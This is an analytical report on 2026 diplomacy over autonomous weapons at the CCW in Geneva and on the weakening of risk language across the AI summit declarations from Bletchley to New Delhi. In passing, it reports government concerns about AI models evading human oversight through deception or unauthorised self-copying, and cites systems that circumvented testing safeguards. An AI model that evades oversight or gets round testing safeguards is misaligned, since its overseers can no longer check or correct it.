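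Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted an assurance that the whole segment "will be stopped" if any party reported a breach of these conditions.

The restrictions would have applied to every observer organisation, including civil society groups, but Russia had the European Union in mind. The EU has attended as an observer since the first review conference in 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia presented itself as defending a technical forum. Its representative said on the Friday that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer" in order "to politicise the discussion".

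Parts of this position have some merit. Observers speak after states at many UN meetings, and a government might fairly ask why a discussion of landmines should include repeated statements on a war. But that war has left mines and unexploded shells, so the subject is arguably relevant. The conditions would not have kept the war out of the discussion anyway, because all 27 EU members are CCW parties and each could have made the same criticism in its own name.

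The last condition was the most far-reaching. Ireland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, called it "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members argued that letting one delegation end the segment would "upend the powers" of the conference president. The United Kingdom objected even to the end-of-day slot for observers, saying it "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States and Panama also objected to the conditions, though on autonomous weapons themselves the United States was closer to Russia than to the EU.

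Both meetings ended without an agenda. Delegations looked for a compromise over the weekend but reportedly had none by Sunday evening. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the Swiss ambassador Julian Thöni opened the review conference on Monday 16 November and that Russia blocked the agenda there as well. Løvold had warned that the five days could in theory pass without any substantive discussion, but Pakistan was already urging the conference to decide on Tuesday, and during the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

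It is not clear that this was a deliberate attempt to delay the talks on autonomous weapons. The timing suited Russia, because it opposed the proposed mandate and the conference was short. But Russia held up two meetings unrelated to autonomous weapons, and it had demanded limits on observers in 2024, when the decision on the mandate was still two years away. The simplest explanation is that Russia wanted to silence the EU and did not mind what else it delayed. When it later wanted to block the negotiating mandate, it did so openly by refusing the wording.

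### Which differences have narrowed

The best evidence of progress is the definition in the expert group's report of September 2026. For years delegations disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was, and some used the lack of a definition as a reason not to discuss rules. The group has agreed by consensus that a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

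In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the definition only a mixed success. The definition does not settle which components belong to a weapon system. For example, a weather station may supply data to a missile battery that can fire without it. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded the station. The final wording requires only that they be "operating together", though the Chair maintained that this meant the same thing.

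Sari doubts it, because many sensors and computers in a modern network may feed data to a weapon, and which of them find the target can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition could cover equipment just because it can contribute. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. He expects such questions to return in any future negotiations.

Agreement was easier because the group was writing elements of an instrument whose legal status nobody had settled. A government can accept a definition more easily while it has no consequences than when it determines which of that government's weapons are illegal. Some of the narrowing may therefore disappear if the parties ever start negotiating a treaty.

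Even so, the 2026 text goes well beyond the principles of 2019. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it did not fully reflect the group's progress. This assessment is useful evidence because the organisation wants a treaty and had every reason to criticise a weak report. The record on the content of possible rules therefore looks more like slow progress than stalemate.

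The parties failed to agree to start negotiations in 2021 and again in 2026, with Russia and the United States the main opponents both times. In 2021 they instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2026 they agreed to elaborate "an instrument", which is somewhat more definite. Better drafting would probably not have persuaded Russia, at least. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that in separate discussions in Geneva on military AI, Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures".

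## Dilution: how the autonomous weapons texts of 2026 were weakened

The Geneva talks produced two texts on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2026, both weaker than their earlier drafts. The expert group adopted its report on 4 September, and the Seventh Review Conference adopted a mandate for further talks in the early hours of 21 November.

Dilution is the weakening of a text during negotiation. The most obvious way to dilute a text is to delete a clause. Negotiators can also keep the clause but add a qualifier such as "where appropriate", which lets each government decide when it applies. They can choose a weaker verb, so that a body "considers" a matter instead of "negotiating" it. Or they can defer the hard question, for example by agreeing to write an instrument but leaving a later meeting to decide whether it will be legally binding.

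Dilution often begins with square brackets, which in a UN draft mark wording that delegations have not agreed on. A delegation that objects to a phrase can put its own alternative in brackets beside it. Under consensus, the original phrase then survives only if that delegation gives way.

How much the September report lost depends on which draft it is compared with, usually the Chair's rolling text of 5 June 2026. No government had formally accepted that text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier version dated 18 December, records only provisional agreement, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state that struck out a clause in September was therefore not breaking a promise, although it was refusing something most other states wanted.

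### What the expert group's report lost

The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, turned the rolling text into a draft report and circulated it on 7 July. According to the United Nations (2026), he sent a revised version on the morning he introduced it to the final session. The table compares these drafts with the report the group adopted.

| Subject | Drafts before the final changes | Report of 4 September |
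|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | Required, along with traceability and explainability | No such requirement |
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Use prohibited if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Prohibition dropped |
| Ethics | A role for ethical considerations | No mention |
| Targets identified by AI | Human review before an attack | No such requirement |
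| Modified weapons | A new legal review after modification | Left for later talks |
| Legal framework | International law in general | International humanitarian law |
| Definition of the weapon | "Functionally integrated" components | Components "operating together" |

The first two rows are connected, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC promotes humanitarian law and attends the talks as an observer. Existing law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit to a military target. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do can hardly know whether an attack would break this rule. The July draft therefore prohibited the use of autonomous weapons in such cases and listed the properties the weapons needed. Traceability and explainability would have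 helped investigators reconstruct an attack and find out why the system chose its target.

The report still addresses this subject. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting on 8 September that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. This requirement seems much weaker, since a commander can understand that a weapon is unreliable.

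These deletions remove guidance on how to obey the law without changing the law itself, so they do not make any unlawful attack lawful. Panama's delegate pointed out at the same meeting that the report is not binding and cannot be read as overriding existing prohibitions.

It is hard to say what a duty to consider ethics would have changed in practice, but the clause on human review was more concrete. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a Washington Post investigation, notes that the American military reportedly used a chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That is about one target every minute and a half, and reviewing each properly would take a lot of people. The weakened report still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but it gives less detail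 on what this involves.

At the September meeting, several states described what they had lost from the text, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Ireland listed predictability, reliability, traceability, ethical perspectives and the review of modified weapons as parts of the June text that had been removed. Norway also listed a requirement for a human to authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Mexico had wanted firmer provisions on testing and preventing bias, although Norway was pleased that the report mentioned bias at all.

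Delegations disagreed about whether the report still reflected the "two-tier" approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Cuba regretted that it did not, while France and Spain said that it did.

The December version was stronger than the June text in one respect, because it restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target while they are aboard, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after they have left. The restriction had disappeared by July, and before the final session began the ICRC was asking states to restore it. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft lacked.

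Brazil said that the wording on predictability had been in all previous versions, but Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants at a January consultation complained that it was missing from the December draft. If they were right, the Chair must have restored it before the summer, and its place in the text was probably never secure.

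### The definition changed for different reasons

The change in the definition is harder to call dilution. Aurel Sari argued in EJIL: Talk! that "operating together" could cover more equipment than "functionally integrated". If he is right, any rules attached to the definition would apply more widely.

The Chair proposed the new phrase on 31 August after listening to the delegations. The transcript of the next day's meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows wide support for it, beyond the United States and Russia. Germany thought it might be a simpler way of saying the same thing. Denmark found it more precise, and Norway and South Africa also supported it. Israel welcomed it because "functionally integrated" had seemed ambiguous and potentially too broad, which is nearly the opposite of Sari's reading.

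Lethality caused more disagreement. The Chair had proposed adding the words "with lethal force", and Israel, Japan and Greece agreed. Belgium feared this would exclude cyber weapons and others that do not kill directly, and said that accepting "lethal" in the definition at all had already been a major concession. Norway, Canada and Denmark preferred "force" alone, though Denmark said it would not block consensus. The adopted text refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". On its own, this wording favours the narrower definition, but the draft under discussion also had a separate paragraph on uses that do not kill anyone.

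Delegations also disagreed about how much a human must decide in advance for a weapon not to count as autonomous. Norway understood the definition to exclude a weapon sent against one particular convoy of tanks on a particular road, but to include one sent against three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield. The Chair had suggested that the human must also determine "the moment of engagement". China objected that this wording would count many non-autonomous weapons as autonomous. It said that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that no operator can know in advance when they will go off.

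These exchanges look like ordinary drafting. States gave reasons, suggested alternatives and sometimes changed their minds, and they did not split along the same lines as they did over a treaty.

### How the last session ended

The Washington Post described the final day differently. In its account, summarised by IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. The UN switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that the edits came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up. One of the Post's sources called the process death by a thousand paper cuts, as InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) also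 reports.

The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting. The American and Russian foreign ministries and the United Nations did not respond to its questions. Austria's statement of 8 September supports the account. Its delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that "a few delegations" had introduced at the last minute, but did not name the delegations.

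Two delegations can make the others choose between dropping a clause and having no report, although they cannot delete the clause from a consensus text themselves. Smaller delegations also have to work out what each proposed change would mean, and a state with ten lawyers can propose changes faster than a state with two can assess them.

On 8 September, the United States delegate gave a more innocent explanation, saying that the group "did not have enough time" to reach consensus on some subjects, including the review of modified weapons, and that future talks should return to them. This may be partly true, but late proposals use up time, and Le Poidevin had reported before the adoption that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft. One diplomat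 took this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

Several of the deleted provisions resembled language in the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, according to Tan, which makes their removal puzzling. Accepting them in Geneva would have required little change from the United States while that directive stood. But President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June, and the new version had not appeared by late September. A government rewriting its rules has reason to avoid endorsing the old ones abroad, even in a non-binding text. This would explain the deletions, though there is no direct evidence that it was the motive.

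### Why treaty supporters still called the text sufficient

Observers differed more in their judgments of the report than on the facts. Løvold described it as heavily watered down. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that weaker rules could lead to more civilian harm and less accountability, but Human Rights Watch still judged the text sufficient to start negotiations. Sari took a position in between, describing the report as a diplomatic breakthrough with a definition of mixed quality.

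The Chair called the outcome "a monumental result" and said that every delegation had made difficult concessions. Germany had wanted more, but "after a few nights rest" its delegate considered the text excellent, given the many ways the process could have failed. The Chair and Germany were comparing the report with having no report, while the critics were comparing it with the June text, so both sides could be right.

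In August the ICRC called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and listed several elements that states must keep, including the requirements on predictability. The group then dropped those requirements. In September the ICRC used the same phrase, but only for the final report "taken together" with everything else the group and its Chair had produced over three years. It also called the report a missed opportunity, though "far from a dead end".

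Supporters of a treaty had a tactical reason to judge the text generously. If they had called it inadequate, opponents could have replied that the experts needed more time. Human Rights Watch's verdict is therefore decent evidence that negotiators could have worked from the report, but weaker evidence that the deletions did little damage. The ICRC said openly that states should resolve the outstanding issues during negotiations rather than use them as a reason for delay.

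This argument assumed that negotiations would start, and the Review Conference had to decide that in November.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A proposal from Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee on new weapons, dominated the Review Conference. It would have had states negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up about three quarters of the membership. The September count of 76 covered only states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, so the difference does not mean that 22 governments had changed their minds.

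Løvold followed the wording of the mandate as it changed on the screen.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Brackets offer "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
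| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

This sequence includes every form of dilution. On Thursday, disputed text was put in brackets. Qualifiers followed, so that new rules were to be developed only "where necessary" and then, in Friday's version, "where appropriate". Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, and the phrase was dropped overnight. Supporters of a treaty then deferred the question of legal force in the hope of keeping the verb, but they finally lost that too, along with the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

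The idea of mixing binding and non-binding elements predated Friday night. Switzerland had said in September that it was open to such a combination, and Norway had suggested that guidelines could accompany a treaty. Their proposals made the concession easier to offer, but both countries wanted a binding part, and the final wording does not promise one.

In November, the vague noun "instrument" probably weakened the text more than the verb "elaborate" did. The UN General Assembly used the same verb in 2019 when it set up the committee that went on to write the UN convention on cybercrime, a project that Russia had sponsored, but that committee's mandate was to elaborate "a comprehensive international convention". States can elaborate an "instrument" for two years and end up with a list of voluntary practices.

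The words "by consensus" also matter a little. The CCW already works by consensus, but Rosert argues that a majority could introduce voting because the written rules do not explicitly require consensus. An explicit requirement in the mandate makes that harder for the body carrying it out.

### How close the outcome came to the least willing state

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, names seven states that wanted a treaty within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Løvold counted about a dozen states that supported that deadline. The United States instead proposed a five-year process with a non-binding result, and Russia refused to negotiate at all.

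The table's entry for the United Kingdom, France and Germany is based on their statements in September, when none of them insisted on a treaty. France said that the mandate "could be" one for negotiations but offered to work towards whatever could win consensus.

| Position | Timetable | Task | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states led by none in particular, including Austria and Brazil | One year | Negotiate | Binding |
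| Peru's proposal, backed by a clear majority | Two years | Negotiate | Binding |
| United Kingdom, France, Germany | None stated | Work towards an agreed mandate; France open to negotiation | Left open |
| United States | Five years | Develop an instrument or guidance | Non-binding |
| Russia | None stated | Discuss | No new rules needed |
| Outcome | Two years | Elaborate an instrument, by consensus | Undecided |

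The outcome fits Underdal's law, which predicts a result no stronger than the least willing state will accept. The majority gave way on the verb and the legal force, while Russia moved little. Still, the result goes somewhat beyond Russia's opening position, because the expert group's task is to produce an instrument. In September, Russia's delegate had said that the group "should remain a forum for discussions" and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

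The two-year timetable matches Peru's proposal, but it was a minor concession to the majority, because a deadline puts pressure on negotiators only if they have agreed what they must complete by then.

Russia may have accepted more than it wanted because it preferred a weak mandate to none. Without a new mandate, supporters of a treaty would have had a strong reason to leave the CCW, and Russia had said in September that taking the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive". State E in the five-state example also accepts a stricter text than it wants rather than have no text.

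Other states had weakened the threat to move the talks outside the CCW, however, and Russia could reasonably expect many of them to stay. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but cautioned against such a move. India and South Korea warned against fragmentation, and Singapore argued that a premature treaty without the states that have significant capabilities would hardly be effective.

This case cannot prove the law, because nobody outside the Russian delegation knows what its real limit was. It might have accepted "negotiate" if the others had held out until morning, or it might have rejected everything. The drafts do show that each change moved the text towards the objectors' position, despite a large and growing number of supporters.

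### What the new mandate leaves undecided

The new mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty, whether it will prohibit anything, and whether it will add to existing law. Russia and the United States can still block any decision to turn the instrument into a binding protocol, and Løvold expects further delaying tactics.

News organisations described the result differently. Bot Mutiny wrote that the talks had collapsed, and ABC News that efforts to set rules had run aground. "Collapsed" is accurate for the negotiating mandate but too strong for the conference, which adopted a decision just before five in the morning. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) wrote more mildly that the talks fell short of hopes for binding rules, and reported humanitarian groups' warnings that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

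Campaigners were harsher about the November mandate than about the September report. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. The political theorist Elke Schwarz thought the outcome cast doubt on whether the whole negotiating framework was viable.

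The tone changed because in September a weak text could still serve as a starting point, and calling it sufficient might help start negotiations. By 21 November, negotiations could not begin for at least two years unless the majority moved to another forum.

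## From Bletchley to New Delhi: how the summit declarations changed

Although no government can block a declaration at the AI summits, the warnings in the declarations became much milder. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. In New Delhi in February 2026, about three times as many governments endorsed a text that mentions only "potential security aspects".

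The ministers' statement from Seoul in May 2024 described severe risks in more detail than the Bletchley declaration had, but the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 contained almost none of this wording.

### Who endorsed each text

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union supported the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) records in a note under the text that New Zealand joined almost a year later.

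The Seoul summit produced a leaders' declaration with an annex on safety science, followed by a longer ministerial statement. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration on 21 May 2024, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement the next day. The signatories of the ministerial statement were close to Bletchley's, except that Brazil, China and Ireland were missing and Mexico and New Zealand were new.

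On 11 February 2025, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries as signatories to the Paris declaration. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Other counts are slightly higher, at 63 in Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* and 64 in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

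The New Delhi figures also rose after the summit. On 21 February 2026, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations. In March, *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the Indian government magazine New India Samachar, reported 91. The undated official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, consisting of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

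### What governments wrote about risk

The table uses the ministerial statement for Seoul because the leaders' declaration is more general and does not mention severe risks or thresholds. A threshold here means the level at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
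| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU (1 November 2023) | 27 countries and the EU (22 May 2024) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (11 February 2025) | 88 countries and organisations (21 February 2026), later 92 |
| Strongest words on risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" | "risks of AI to information integrity" | "potential security aspects" |
| Severe harm | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Nothing | Nothing |
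| Testing | Developers responsible for safety testing; governments to work on testing tools | Outside evaluation of models; shared testing guidelines | Nothing | "Benchmarks" in a voluntary collection of resources |
| Thresholds | None, though countries could classify risks themselves | Governments plan to identify them with companies and researchers | None | None |
| Main promise to act | Support a network of research on AI safety | Develop proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit | Keep addressing risks to information integrity; start work on public-interest AI and jobs | Work to "foster shared understanding" |
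| Typical verbs | Affirm, resolve, encourage | Recognise, acknowledge, plan | Launched, recognise, note | Take note, recognise |

The Bletchley declaration combined strong language with weak obligations. Governments used "resolve" four times, each time to promise cooperation, research or dialogue. They agreed to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of the most capable models, which left each government to judge when to act. They also recognised that national approaches might differ. The declaration therefore had almost no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense.

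The Seoul ministers turned the general warning into specific risks that could be tested for. A model might help "non-state actors" to make chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight through deception, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers wanted to identify which capabilities could pose severe risks and where the thresholds lay, "with the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the next summit. This was not an obligation, but none of the other texts gives governments a task on severe risk with a deadline.

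When the deadline came, the Paris signatories did not mention thresholds in their statement, though governments may have continued that work elsewhere. They commended the earlier summits for their work on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Their only sentence on risk concerns information integrity, roughly whether people can trust what they read and see.

### The missing words in the New Delhi text

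The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", as Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) pointed out after the summit. It does not contain "safe", "harm" or "threshold" either. "Risk" or "risks" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration and once in the Paris statement.

Bologa slightly misquotes the declaration as saying that "potential security aspects remain important". The endorsers wrote that "deepening our understanding" of those aspects remains important, which is weaker. The error makes the declaration look a little stronger than it is, so her argument does not depend on it.

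Word counts can miss dangers that governments discuss under another name. The New Delhi Declaration has a section called "Secure and Trusted AI", and security can cover much of what others call safety. But the section recognises only "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". It also welcomes the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone may use, but contains no request that developers run the benchmarks.

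The words "risk" and "safety" were already missing from the declaration before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that officials sent to EU governments on 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration. It is almost identical to the final text and contains neither word. Officials had labelled this draft "revised", so an earlier one may have contained them. Without that earlier draft, it is impossible to say whether India left the words out from the start or dropped them at another government's request.

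The Paris statement was also largely finished before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that EU governments voted unanimously to endorse it on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Leaders at these meetings mostly decide whether to sign. Officials do any bargaining over the wording beforehand, and it leaves much less of a public record than the bracketed text shown on screen in Geneva.

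### Weaker wording and a change of subject

A declaration with less about danger is not necessarily diluted, because it may be about something else. If a host sets out to write about access to computing power, the absence of thresholds reflects the choice of topic, though critics can still regret that choice.

The declarations covered development from the beginning. At Bletchley, governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, but this was a small part of the text, which mentioned energy only as something AI might improve. In Seoul, "innovation" and "inclusivity" each had their own section beside "safety", and ministers encouraged companies to consider their energy use. The Paris priorities were largely about access, markets, work and the environment. The New Delhi text has seven themes, which the hosts called chakras. It begins with access to AI resources,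 and security is one of the seven.

There is a reasonable case for this. A government with no frontier AI company on its territory has no one to apply a threshold to, while expensive computing power and a shortage of trained people limit what it can do every day. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, welcomed the agreement on spreading AI resources so that they "can reach everyone in society" (The Week, *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The New Delhi summit was also the first of the summits in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). But severe risks also concern countries with no AI industry, because a cyberattack or a biological weapon developed with a model's help could do great damage there.

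The verbs in the declarations show how firmly governments wrote about the topics they chose, which helps to distinguish dilution from a change of subject. At the Paris summit, the founding members "launched" a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency. The host had moved the discussion away from severe risks, but it had some concrete measures to announce on the new subjects.

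The New Delhi declaration is vague about almost everything. Its endorsers "take note" of initiatives six times, a phrase that in UN resolutions expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, once in the Paris statement, and never in the Bletchley or Seoul texts. Even on access to AI, the host's preferred subject, the endorsers only took note of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter. The Paris statement thus differed from the earlier texts mainly in subject, while the New Delhi declaration covered similar subjects to Paris but used weaker wording throughout.

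### More signatories to satisfy

A host that wants many signatures has good reason to leave out anything a government might refuse to sign. The number of countries signing fits this explanation fairly well, since it roughly doubled from Seoul to Paris and then rose by more than half at New Delhi. Bologa thinks the broad support for the New Delhi text was "by design".

The range of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration best explains its noncommittal wording. Taking note of a voluntary charter, as the text does, commits a government to nothing. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the declaration, and it is hard to think of a firm commitment on AI that all six would accept.

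But the causation may also run the other way, since a mild text attracts signatures whatever the reason for its mildness. Governments that endorsed the New Delhi text after the summit, like any late signatories of the Paris statement, accepted wording that the host had already published. A rising number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that the host gave anything up to get them.

The number of signatories also cannot explain why the ministers' text from Seoul was more specific than the Bletchley declaration. Almost as many governments had to agree to the ministers' text, and it was more specific than the declaration that only eleven leaders had signed the day before. China's absence from the ministers' list may have made agreement easier, but China had accepted the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, and the texts contain no sign that it objected to anything in Seoul.

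Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the New Delhi list. Most of the original group therefore endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm and later a text without one. The governments that joined at New Delhi were not all hostile to safety language. They included Finland and Norway, whose leaders seven months later backed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warned of "serious risks to safety and security".

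If France softened the Paris statement to collect signatures, it only partly succeeded. Six of the Bletchley countries do not appear on the list Canada published: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Hosts with other aims

The British government called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. It then co-chaired the Seoul summit with South Korea, which added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. France and India co-chaired the next one, the AI Action Summit, according to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). India followed with the AI Impact Summit. The declarations from the first two summits included wording on severe risks, but this wording was dropped at the AI Action Summit, the first that the United Kingdom did not help run.

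The host's influence accounts for the sharpest break in the series of declarations and for the topics that replaced safety. The Paris text covered market concentration, energy and public-interest AI, while the New Delhi text covered affordable access and skills. The host's interests should influence a text's subject more under open endorsement than they would in the CCW.

This kind of explanation can become circular if we infer the host's aims from the text those aims are supposed to explain. The names of the summits and the choice of chairs provide some independent evidence. Bologa's description of a gradual shift, with Seoul moving beyond the frontier laboratories, is accurate for the range of subjects. On severe risks, however, the Seoul ministers went further than Bletchley, and the decline began only when the chairs changed.

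India probably chose the declaration's subject to reflect its own priorities, but kept the wording mild to get more signatures. A host concerned only with access could have written a stronger commitment on it, and perhaps accepted fewer endorsers. Without the earlier drafts, this explanation is an inference.

### New governments in London and Washington

The United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, declined to sign at Paris, and then endorsed the New Delhi text. Both countries changed government between the Seoul and Paris summits. Labour replaced the Conservatives in the United Kingdom in July 2024, and Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as US president in January 2025. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) is still labelled as dating from the previous Conservative government.

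The change of US administration fits the timing as well as the change of hosts does, so we cannot tell from the dates alone which explanation is right. The Paris summit suggests that the hosts mattered more, because Trump took office only three weeks before it opened, long after France and India had chosen its themes. The new administration may have asked for late changes to the wording, but it still did not sign.

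Neither co-chair had a new leader. Emmanuel Macron has been president of France since 2017, and Narendra Modi was India's prime minister throughout. A change of government therefore cannot explain why Macron's government accepted the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley and fifteen months later hosted a summit whose statement contained no similar warning.

That explanation fits New Delhi better. By 2026 India had seen the United States refuse one declaration, and it could guess what kind of text the United States would endorse. The declaration that the United States did endorse contains no commitment to test models or limit their risks, which would fit a host trying to win over the most important reluctant country. But India might have written the same text without considering Washington, because the text also suited its own priorities.

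### France returns to the subject of safety

In November 2026, outside the summit series, Macron hosted a meeting that produced a much firmer text. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The French version is titled Paris Call. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing risks, including loss of control. The developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training.

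This lends some support to the argument about numbers, since a tenth as many governments agreed on far more than the endorsers in New Delhi had. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the major non-signatories included the United States, China, Google and Meta, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. She also noted the lack of shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. Much of it is hedged in the familiar way. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories only recognised the value of better incident reporting.

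The Paris Call complicates the explanation based on hosts, because a host's aims can evidently change without a change of leader. The same president hosted both Paris meetings, 21 months apart, but the texts have little in common. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the company commitments from Seoul among the earlier work it builds on, but not the Paris statement of 2025 or the New Delhi Declaration.

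Events are the most likely reason for the shift. The Finnish president's call in September referred to capable AI systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. This came only seven months after New Delhi, and neither the number of signatories nor a change of government would have predicted it. It is consistent with the worked example of five states, because a worsening status quo makes governments willing to accept more. However, the United States and China were not among the governments that changed position.

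### Geneva in 2027

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as its two priorities. The word "safe" has returned to the host's plans, though safe use could mean only sensible rules for using AI in hospitals and schools. The office has kept the framework "sufficiently open" to allow for new developments.

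Switzerland chose this direction in August 2026, before the autumn's calls for testing. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the aim as partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the meeting, and does not mention a declaration. Many of those consulted for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) would like the summit to go further than a declaration, and were frustrated with summits that produce principles but do not carry them out. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland is preparing the summit with the United Arab Emirates, which will host the next one in 2028.

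## Refusing to sign: the United States and United Kingdom at Paris

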